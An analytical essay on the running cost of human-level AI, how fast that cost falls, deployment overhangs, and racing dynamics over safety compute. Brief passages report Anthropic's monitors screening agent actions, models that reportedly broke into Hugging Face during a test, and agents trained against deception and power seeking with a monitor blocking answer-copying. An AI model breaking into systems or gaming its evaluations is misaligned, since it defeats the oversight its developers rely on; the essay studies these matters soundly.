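Suppose an AI attempts a day of the engineer's work for 3% of the wage, or $24, and succeeds half the time. Without checking, each success costs $48. If another engineer spends an hour checking each attempt, at $100 an hour, each success costs $248 and the cost ratio rises from 0.06 to 0.31. Checking is almost free when a computer can do it, as with a formal proof, but in physics it can take an expert. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, and the specialists then found that the errors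 were in their own solutions.

### From single tasks to a whole job

All the low ratios above come from tasks that the AI can already do reasonably often. The harder tasks in a whole job could have much higher ratios.

An AI can complete a longer task by retrying until it succeeds. Ord has suggested that an agent's success rate has a half-life, halving each time the task gets longer by one horizon. *Agent economics* combines this half-life with the price of inference, which makes the AI's cost per success grow exponentially with task length, while the human's cost grows only in proportion to it. The table applies the half-life to an AI whose attempts each cost 3% of the human price, assuming that checking is free.

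| Length of task compared with the horizon | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Cost ratio per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 50% | 0.06 |
| 2 times | 25% | 0.12 |
| 5 times | 3% | 0.96 |
| 8 times | 0.4% | 7.7 |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 31 |

The AI costs less than a person on tasks up to about five times its horizon, but quickly becomes unaffordable on longer ones. Even if each attempt cost a tenth as much, the break-even point would rise only to about 8.4 times the horizon. A later analysis, which Ord thinks is probably right, found that success rates fall more slowly with task length than a half-life implies. If so, the AI would break even at about 15 times its horizon.

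Another way is to spend more on a single attempt. Greenblatt expects that, in fields where answers are easy to check, there is a range in which using eight times the inference compute might double the length of task an AI can do. A person's cost only doubles when the task is twice as long, so the AI's cost relative to the person's rises fourfold. An AI that starts at 3% of a person's cost would then cost more than the person on tasks about six times as long.

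Repeated attempts help only if the AI has some chance of succeeding each time. METR (2026) tested this limit on a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. After interviewing two of the leading human contributors, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. It let AI agents spend about $10,000 each over five days, mostly on chips for experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the training speed by about 1.5%, which people would have done for about $3,750. A company that paid for the whole run would therefore have spent about 2.7 times as much as it would have spent on people.

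The same agent was cheaper than people until it had spent about $3,300. METR's explanation is that an agent finds the improvements within its ability quickly and cheaply, but running it again doesn't help it find harder ones. The crossover point is very uncertain. It would fall to $120 if people could make a 1% improvement for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. METR also thinks its agents ran experiments inefficiently, but doubts that fixing this would have made them much better in the end.

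A small amount of work beyond the AI's reach can dominate the cost of a job. Suppose an AI can do 90% of an engineer's work at a cost ratio of 0.03 and the other 10% at a ratio of 25. The ratio for the whole job is

0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 25 ≈ 2.5

so the AI costs two and a half times as much as the engineer, even though it is very cheap for most of the work. An employer could instead use the AI for the 90% and pay a person for the rest, which would cost about 13% of the original wage. That makes the test harder for the first system able to do everything, because it has to compete with a person who already uses cheap AI. If the ratio on the last 10% were 5 instead of 25, the system would do the whole job for about half the wage, but the mixed arrangement would still cost only a quarter as much.

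In many jobs the last 10% may be a different kind of work from the tasks METR uses. METR notes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Chandra and colleagues write that in physics research, a calculation with a definite answer comes only late, after someone has chosen the question and turned it into something that can be calculated. They found that current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler one when the original is too hard. They expect more advanced problems to need more resources.

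Ord's critic accepts that the first human-level AI may cost more than human labour, but expects cheap versions soon afterwards. The half-life calculation gives one reason to agree. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, the AI costs 31 times as much as a person. If the horizon doubles, the same task is only five times as long, and the AI costs slightly less than the person even if the price of an attempt stays the same. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, or one doubling in less than four months. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. At METR's earlier estimate of one doubling every seven months, the AI would cost more than a person on such a task for about seven months.

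## How fast the cost falls, and whether deployment then jumps

A system that does the engineer's $800 of daily work for $20,000 has a cost ratio of 25. How long it stays more expensive than the engineer depends on how quickly developers can cut the cost of doing the same work. If the ratio is r when the system arrives, and the cost falls by a factor of f each year, the ratio after t years is r ÷ f<sup>t</sup>. The AI reaches parity, meaning that it costs the same as a person, when

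t = ln r ÷ ln f

If the cost falls tenfold a year, a system that starts at 100 times the human cost takes two years to reach parity, and one that starts at three times the human cost takes about six months. The $20,000 system takes about 17 months.

An error in f usually matters more than an error in r. If the system cost $200,000 a day instead of $20,000, a tenfold fall each year would make up the difference in one extra year. If the cost fell threefold a year instead of tenfold, every period would be about twice as long.

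Parity only roughly marks the end of the expensive period. Suppose another engineer needs half a day, or $400, to check each day of the AI's work. An employer then breaks even only when the AI's own cost falls to $400 a day, which happens three to four months after parity if costs fall tenfold each year.

### How fast prices have fallen

Researchers estimate f by choosing a benchmark score and tracking the price of the cheapest model that can reach it. Epoch AI did this in 2025 for six benchmarks and found that prices had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. These are prices per token, so they don't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use on each answer. The steepest falls had all happened within the previous year, and Epoch AI wasn't sure they would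 last.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) corrected for this by working out what each model cost to run on a whole benchmark. It found that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The estimated factor was 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5), and 11.7 on a mock olympiad qualifying exam. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems and the benchmark closest to the engineer's job, the estimate was 4.7, but it was based on only 13 data points. The interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the data are compatible with no fall at all.

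They also separated the causes. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so sellers can't add much to the cost of the chips, and falling prices for these models mostly reflect better technology. For open-weight models, the cost of a given score fell about 4.6 times a year. Hardware for the same performance gets about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.43. The remaining factor of about three comes from what they call algorithmic progress, a broad category that includes better training data and distillation. The extra fall among all models, compared with open-weight ones, gives a rough measure of competition. For the science test,

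3.22 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 1.15 (competition) ≈ 5.3

On the mathematics exam, competition accounted for a factor of about 2.5.

Competition may do little to shorten an expensive period. If $20,000 is the actual cost of the chips, the developer has no profit margin to cut, and at first it may have no competitor. So 4.6 is a better guide to f than the faster falls for all models.

The newest estimate is higher. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of achieving a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by a factor of 13 a year. The factor was 16 to 19 in mathematics and 7 to 10 in games. In their most striking example, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6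 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

The cost of achieving a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, at a rate of 75 times a year, and slowed to 4.7 times a year two years later. If the quarterly fall shrinks steadily between those two points, the $20,000 system reaches parity in about 10 months. But Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competition removes it. That part of the early fall wouldn't happen for a system whose price only covers its chips.

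Several slower figures track the price of a class of product, or what customers pay, rather than the cost of a fixed level of capability. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, but today's mid-tier model can do much more than its predecessor. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the price American businesses pay per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents. Some of that fall probably came from customers choosing cheaper models, since frontier models' share of usage dropped from 53% to 45% between early August and September.

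The consultancy Gartner (2026) forecasts that running a model with a trillion parameters will cost over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, an average fall of at least 1.6 times a year. Because the forecast is for a model of fixed size, it gives a rough idea of how slowly costs might fall if nobody could make a human-level system smaller or shorten its reasoning.

The table shows how long each rate would take to reach parity.

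| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Starting at 3 times human cost | Starting at 25 times | Starting at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gartner, model of fixed size | 2.3 years | 6.8 years | 9.8 years |
| 4.6 times | Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models | 9 months | 2.1 years | 3 years |
| 10 times | Round figure | 6 months | 1.4 years | 2 years |
| 13 times | Roodman and Bye, average | 5 months | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
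| 75 times | Roodman and Bye, newly reached scores | 3 months | 9 months | 1.1 years |

For the $20,000 system, most of the evidence points to somewhere between nine months and a little over two years.

All these rates come from benchmarks, and the cost of completing benchmark tasks may fall faster than the cost of doing a whole job. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that real work also involves retries, checking and a person who signs off on the result, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly. Another pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain some of the fall in prices. A subsidy can bring the price to parity, but the developer would then lose money on every copy it ran.

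The cost of the best performance, by contrast, has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the record-holding model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, although they had only five to seven record-holders per benchmark. If this continues, the first human-level system could become cheap while its developer is running a stronger one at great expense.

### What o3's scores cost later

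OpenAI's o3 cost far more than people when it first matched them on ARC-AGI, but other models later reached the same scores for much less. This is one of the few cases in which someone also measured the human cost.

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on its ARC-AGI benchmark at two settings (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). With six attempts at each puzzle, the model scored 75.7% and used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% and used 57 million tokens per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

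The usual figure for the more powerful setting was about $3,000 a puzzle, but OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so every price for it is an estimate. ARC Prize has changed its estimate twice. It now uses the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for a later model, o3-pro, which gives $4,560 a puzzle at the powerful setting and about $26 at the cheaper one.

*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that, eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for 49 cents a puzzle, and Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, scored 87.5% for about $44 a puzzle.

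| Score | o3 preview, December 2024 | Cost ratio | Gemini 3, November 2025 | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 75% | $26 | 5 | $0.49 | 0.1 |
| 87.5% | $4,560 | 900 | about $44 | 9 |

At the lower score, the cost of AI fell 53-fold in less than a year, from five times the human cost to a tenth of it. That is almost 80-fold a year, close to Roodman and Bye's rate for newly reached scores. At the higher score, the cost fell about a hundredfold, but AI still cost nine times as much as a person. The length of the expensive period therefore depended heavily on which score counted as human-level, even for one model on one set of puzzles.

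The estimated fall in cost depends on the guess about o3's price. The *Addendum* used an older estimate of $200 for the cheaper setting, which would make the fall about 400-fold instead of 53-fold.

The cost of doing well on ARC-AGI may also have been unusually easy to reduce. By the time of the o3 results, a combination of many small, inexpensive programs from a public competition already scored 81% on one version of the test, although none of them could do general work. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. A human-level engineer's abilities are much broader than those the test measures, and developers can't optimise for them as easily.

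For at least four months after the o3 preview, people knew that an AI could do this well but couldn't use one that did. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, and The Decoder reported that it scored 41% and 53% at its low and medium settings. Even so, ARC Prize found that the medium setting was the strongest publicly available model it had tested.

### Where the savings come from

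Developers have ways to reduce the price per token, the tokens per attempt and the number of attempts.

Distillation can reduce all three, because the new model has fewer parameters and makes fewer false starts. But Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which models can't have strong general abilities, however well they are distilled. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A distilled AI engineer might pass the same tests as the original but fail more often on unfamiliar work.

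A developer can also keep a large model but use less of it at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer divides much of the network into parts called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. A model with a trillion parameters might use 50 billion for each token, which cuts the arithmetic to a twentieth, although the chips must still hold all trillion in memory. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cheapest open-weight models with high science scores were often mixture-of-experts models, while models that use all their parameters for every token levelled off at an error rate of about 40%. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, though, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

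Storing a model's parameters at lower precision takes less memory. A trillion parameters need about 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, but only half a terabyte at 4 bits. Lower precision also makes inference faster, because chips spend much of that time moving parameters out of memory. Engineers can often convert a trained model without retraining it, though rounding too coarsely makes its answers worse.

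Better software can get more tokens from the same chips. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than producing them one by one. Engineers can also compress a model's working memory of the text so far, which helps most with long reasoning.

Chips are improving faster at running AI agents than their raw speed suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The first measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which often limit how fast a model runs.

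Developers can train models to reason in fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, roughly a ninth as many. Each token cost more, however, so the total cost fell only about threefold. That is equivalent to about fivefold a year, close to the rate for open-weight models.

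Some improvements come from reorganising the model's work, and Helm-Burger expected a human-level system to find improvements of this kind for itself. The Decoder reported that the company Poetiq raised GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzles, to 75% by changing only the prompts and the code around the model. One observer replied that the method was specific to the puzzles and might not carry over to real work.

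The savings multiply. If lower precision halved the cost, better chips cut it by a factor of 1.4, a smaller active model by three and shorter reasoning by another three, the total would be

2 × 1.4 × 3 × 3 ≈ 25

and the $20,000 system would cost about as much as the engineer. But a developer can use each saving only once. A laboratory building a human-level system in 2026 would probably use lower precision and a mixture of experts from the start, and the $20,000 would already include those savings.

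### Two kinds of deployment overhang

A deployment overhang, or unused capacity to run copies, can arise in two ways, and a high running cost affects them differently.

An immediate overhang exists when a model is expensive to train but cheap to run, as in Karnofsky's calculation. In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Kidd expects high running costs to reduce this kind of overhang.

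A delayed overhang builds up when a human-level model is expensive to run at first. During the expensive period, companies keep installing chips, and employers learn what the system could do for them if it were cheaper. The chips run other models or train new ones in the meantime, but their owners can move them to the human-level system once that becomes profitable. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. If each agent needed a thousand times as much computing power, the same chips could run only about 2 million. If that requirement then fell to the level of the cheap models, those chips could run nearly 2 billion of the human-level agents.

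Kidd's reassurance therefore applies to the day the system arrives. A high running cost removes the overhang at that point but can create one later.

### From 10,000 copies to 4 million

Suppose a developer has enough chips to run 10,000 copies at $20,000 a day each. If every year its computing capacity doubles and the computing power each copy needs falls by 90%, the number of copies it can run grows 20-fold a year.

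| Time since arrival | Cost of one copy per day | Copies the chips could run |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $20,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 year | $2,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 years | $200 | 4 million |

Capacity grows smoothly but very fast, rising by about 28% a month and doubling in less than three months. When the system reaches parity, after about 17 months, the chips could run roughly 660,000 copies.

Both assumptions are open to question. If the cost falls tenfold a year, only part of that comes from each copy needing less computing power. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins also reduce the price of a copy, but they don't let installed chips run more copies. Gundlach and colleagues' figure for algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, is a better estimate of how fast the computing power per copy falls. But the supply of chips has been growing faster than the simulation assumes. Anthropic's spending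 on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI, and the world's capacity to run agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year.

| Yearly growth in capacity | Yearly fall in computing power per copy | Copies after 1 year | Copies after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | 200,000 | 4 million |
| 2 times | 3 times | 60,000 | 360,000 |
| 4.6 times | 3 times | 140,000 | 1.9 million |

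The last row uses the measured rates and gives about half the original answer. So the simulation is roughly right, although it overestimates the contribution of efficiency and underestimates that of new chips.

These figures are for how many copies the developer could run, but the number it runs also depends on demand. At $20,000 a day, it might find buyers for only a few thousand copies. If most employers want the system only once it costs less than the engineer, the number in use could rise from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a few weeks of that point, even though capacity has been growing steadily. But wages and needs vary, which would spread out the rise. A law firm that pays its lawyers $4,000 a day would start buying long before a company that pays its clerks $200.

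### When the saving arrives all at once

Costs usually fall in steps, when someone releases a cheaper model, and a single step can be very large. In Epoch AI's 2025 price data, GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and scored 79% on a set of mathematics problems. Nine weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, which scored the same for 26 cents, a 29-fold reduction. A price cut that large would bring the cost of the $20,000 system below the engineer's wage with a single release.

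GPT-4o mini didn't match the larger model on graduate-level science questions, so its achievement was narrower than the mathematics score suggests. On the science questions, the price of matching GPT-4o fell to $6 in June, $2.19 in September and 12 cents in December. An AI that has to do a whole job can become cheap only when a smaller model is good enough at all the necessary tasks, so its price might fall at this slower rate. But even on the science questions, the price fell 18-fold between September and December.

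Suppose the human-level system costs $20,000 a day for a year while the developer's chips double. By the end, the developer could run 20,000 copies. If the developer then finishes a distilled model that needs a tenth of the computing power, it could run 200,000 the next day. The total is the same as in the smooth case, but nine-tenths of the copies become available in a single day.

If all the savings arrive at once after two years, the number of copies jumps a hundredfold, from 40,000 to 4 million. The price falls from 25 times the engineer's wage to a quarter of it without passing through the levels in between, so it would skip the stage in which Ord expects new groups of customers to appear. The developer's own staff might have some warning from smaller experiments, but outsiders would have no gradual fall in price to extrapolate from.

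### What a deliberate delay would do

A developer with a cheap human-level model might delay deployment for safety testing, or a government might require a delay. Chips would keep arriving during the delay, so more copies could start running when it ends.

The developer with capacity for 200,000 copies after one year might wait six months before releasing the system. If its chips keep doubling each year but it stops improving the system's efficiency, its capacity grows by a factor of 1.4, to about 280,000. If it also keeps improving efficiency at the original rate, capacity grows 4.5 times, to nearly 900,000. The jump is therefore much larger when a delay restricts only deployment than when it also stops work on efficiency. Gwern's developer, which keeps the system in-house while making it cheaper, would produce the same kind of jump without intending to delay anything.

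The delay doesn't increase the number of copies running at any later date. Without it, the developer could also have run about 900,000 copies after 18 months, and might have used profits from early sales to buy more chips. With the delay, all the copies become available at once instead of over six months, so employers and governments have less time to adjust once deployment begins. But safety researchers get six months with a system that hasn't yet spread, and they can test the cheap model that the public will use.

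A rule against distillation would work differently, because the system would stay expensive and only the stock of chips would grow. But researchers could still use smaller models to find better methods while the rule was in force. When it ended, the developer could apply those methods in its next training run, and much of the delayed fall in cost could come with a single model.

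## What competition does to the use of scarce computing power

A developer with enough chips for 10,000 copies of the $20,000-a-day system spends $200 million a day running them. It can sell their work, use them to make the next model cheaper or better, or put them on safety research. A developer with a close rival may feel it can spare very few copies for safety.

### What a copy is worth in each use

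The developer loses money on any copy it sells at the engineer's wage, so it needs customers who will pay far more. Suppose it finds buyers for 2,000 copies at $30,000 a day, for a total profit of $20 million a day. It has no profitable customers for the other 8,000 copies.

Gwern expected a developer to use such copies to produce training data for a cheaper model. If that model earns $600 a day per copy, as in the earlier example, and the developer sells 100,000 copies, the developer makes $60 million a day. Using the 8,000 copies to finish that model a day sooner is then worth about $60 million. Safety research is harder to justify financially. It might prevent a disaster that would hurt everyone, but the developer pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit.

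Using AI to build the next model already seems worthwhile. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Moving some compute to safety might slow a developer down less than it fears. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that begins with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Gan assumes these shares, and also assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. Doubling the safety share by taking five percentage points from capability research would then slow capability research by about 5%. In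 the scenario, getting from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months, and Gan's equations imply that the shift would delay this by about 18 days.

The developer could take the compute from customers instead, which would keep the next model on schedule. Gan finds this better if customers would get more than about 64% of the compute once the frontier stops advancing, because delaying that point would postpone a large gain for them. In a scenario that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking compute from customers and using most of it early lowers the chance to 51%. But Gan is working out what a regulator should require, and a developer that considers only its own profits has less reason to take compute from either source.

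Gan favours early spending because what researchers learn early reduces the danger at every later stage, which supports doing safety research during the expensive period. However, Gan's model measures safety effort by its share of compute, which leaves out a reason to wait. Once a copy costs a tenth as much, the same budget pays for ten times as much research.

### Two developers with the same choice

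Suppose developers A and B have equally expensive human-level systems, and the market for a cheap version is worth $100 billion. Each can assign its spare copies to safety research or to cutting costs. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one cuts costs, it reaches the cheap version first and takes 90% of the market.

A disaster would leave both with nothing. Its probability is 10% if both work on safety, 30% if only one cuts costs and 50% if both do. The table gives their expected earnings in billions of dollars.

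| | B works on safety | B cuts costs |
|---|---|---|
| A works on safety | A: 45, B: 45 | A: 7, B: 63 |
| A cuts costs | A: 63, B: 7 | A: 25, B: 25 |

A does better by cutting costs whatever B does. If B works on safety, A gets 63 instead of 45, and if B cuts costs, A gets 25 instead of 7. The same is true for B, so both cut costs and get 25 each, although they would get 45 each if both worked on safety. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither developer is reckless or ignorant of the danger.

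The result depends heavily on the assumption that the first cheap system takes 90% of the market. If it took only 60% and B worked on safety, A would earn $45 billion by doing the same and $42 billion by cutting costs. If B cut costs, A would earn $28 billion by working on safety and $25 billion by cutting costs too. Both developers would then choose safety. A developer short of chips may be unable to serve 90% of a market however early it arrives, and DeepSeek undercut OpenAI's o1 only four months after OpenAI announced it. Being first may therefore be worth less than the 90% figure suggests.

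A long lead also changes the choice. Suppose A is a year ahead, safety work would take six months, and A will take 90% of the market whatever either developer does. A earns $81 billion if both work on safety, and $63 billion if it cuts costs while B works on safety. B also prefers safety, because rushing would raise the risk without winning it more customers. But this result depends on A knowing that it is a year ahead and expecting to keep that lead. If A were only four months ahead, B would catch up before A finished the safety work, and the payoffs in the first table would apply again.

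### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the same problem more generally, with any number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

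A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, and that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

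Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But its AI also becomes more dangerous by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

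s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, and when μ is small, which means that skimping on safety gains a lot of ground compared with skill.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second team:

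s = lead ÷ e

again up to a maximum of 1. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to set its own safety lower than the leader's by more than the size of the lead. At this level of s, winning that way would be so dangerous that the second team does no better than if it let the leader win. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, an 80% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows 0.4, and a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety.

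The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas, including the case in which each team knows only its own capability.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The zeros are cases where cutting precautions helps a team so little that every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut its precautions.

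The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model rests on simple assumptions. There is one race with one winner, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and each unit of safety sets a developer back exactly one unit. In reality, safety could slow developers much less. If doubling safety research delays a developer by 18 days, as Gan's equations imply, precautions take away little speed and μ is effectively high, which makes the race safer. The model also leaves out compute, but Gan mentions later work by Jensen and colleagues in which racing developers divide the compute they buy between safety and performance.

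### What developers disclose

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how the company divides its research compute. It also covers how much AI research AI itself performs and how well Anthropic oversees its AI agents. Anthropic included compute partly because it is one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

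About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. The share was 12% for research done by AI. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. If they used equal amounts of compute and the 12% share from July still applied, roughly 3,600 of them were working on safety.

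Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counts work as capability work when it advances capability and safety equally. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the figures leave out compute for safety classifiers, which check for misuse. It also repeats Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a low share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a low share of effort. The figures cover only one week, which is a small sample, and Anthropic chose both the week and the definitions.

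Safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, even for someone with no stake in the answer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their work to get around it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss capability research under another label. Anthropic applies the same principle to mixed work.

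The 6% is a share of research compute, so the share of all compute must be lower. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier laboratory, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If research takes about 73% of that and safety takes 6% of the research, safety research gets a little over 4% of the total, or roughly $400 million a quarter. That is a lot of money for safety research, and at the current growth rate the same share would be worth four times as much a year later. But research that Anthropic counts as capability work would still get almost 16 times as much as safety research.

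No other leading developer seems to have published a comparable safety share. Epoch AI assumed that 44% of OpenAI's chips were running models in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how OpenAI divided the rest. Gan mentions a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Shares of money and compute aren't directly comparable, but the gap between a third and 6% is large.

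### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In 2023 OpenAI made a much larger commitment, promising to devote, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. It set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to do the work.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to giving it the promised 20%.

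Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute would have quickly shrunk as a share of the company's total, because OpenAI set it at 20% of what it had in 2023. If the total has tripled every year, as the company's own graphs suggest, that amount was less than 1% of the total three years later. A promise to spend a fixed share of all future compute would have grown with the total, but it would also have required OpenAI to set aside far more compute in the years when chips were scarcest.

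### Where safety and profit point the same way

Lower costs also make a system easier to test, which the two-firm example leaves out by treating cost cutting and safety as opposites. A rare failure that takes 10,000 hours of running the system to find would cost $100 million to find at $10,000 an hour, but $100,000 at $10 an hour. Monitoring gets cheaper too. Anthropic screens each action its agents take before they carry it out. In August it screened over a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000. IT之家 reports that another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer checking and passes the 50 or so most urgent to people. Nobody could afford checks on that scale with a model that costs thousands of dollars an hour.

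A developer could fairly argue that making the system cheaper is part of making it safe, because lower costs make large-scale testing affordable. But the same savings make mass deployment profitable, and a competing developer might deploy before testing is done.

Safety failures can also cost a developer sales. In the two-firm example, cutting costs gains a developer $18 billion whether or not its rival does the same. A developer that expected carelessness to cost it more than $18 billion in lost customers, lawsuits and repairs would do better to work on safety. This pressure is weakest early in the expensive period, when a system has few customers and most of its failures happen inside the laboratory. Some pressure exists even then. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its frontier training after its models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

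### Calls to slow down together

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI now argue publicly for pacing development. In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the main stage of training. They would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's.

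Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it doesn't affect pretraining loss. A limit on that loss alone would therefore leave a developer free to use its expensive copies to improve a model through reinforcement learning.

Developers in the position of A and B would make these calls, because each would earn more if both slowed down. But they could also keep racing until they had a way to trust each other. Anthropic says it would expect its published numbers to change if developers coordinated on pacing, which suggests that competition has some effect on how it uses compute today. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes independent checks on how companies use their compute, which could provide some of that trust.

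Publishing more information carries a risk if Armstrong and colleagues are right. A loss curve shows rivals how capable a developer is, and in their model that knowledge can make teams cut their precautions. A verified figure for safety research instead shows a rival that it can be careful too without falling behind. Their model doesn't allow for agreements based on such figures, although they suggest that better coordination could let teams escape the equilibrium.

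### AI agents that did alignment research

If a developer did assign copies to safety, the copies could probably do some useful work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to run teams of five AI agents. Each team tried to make a small open-weight model less prone to one of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

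An agent read the existing research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code and rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used test data. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and kept trying for up to 48 hours. The evaluation disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general ability.

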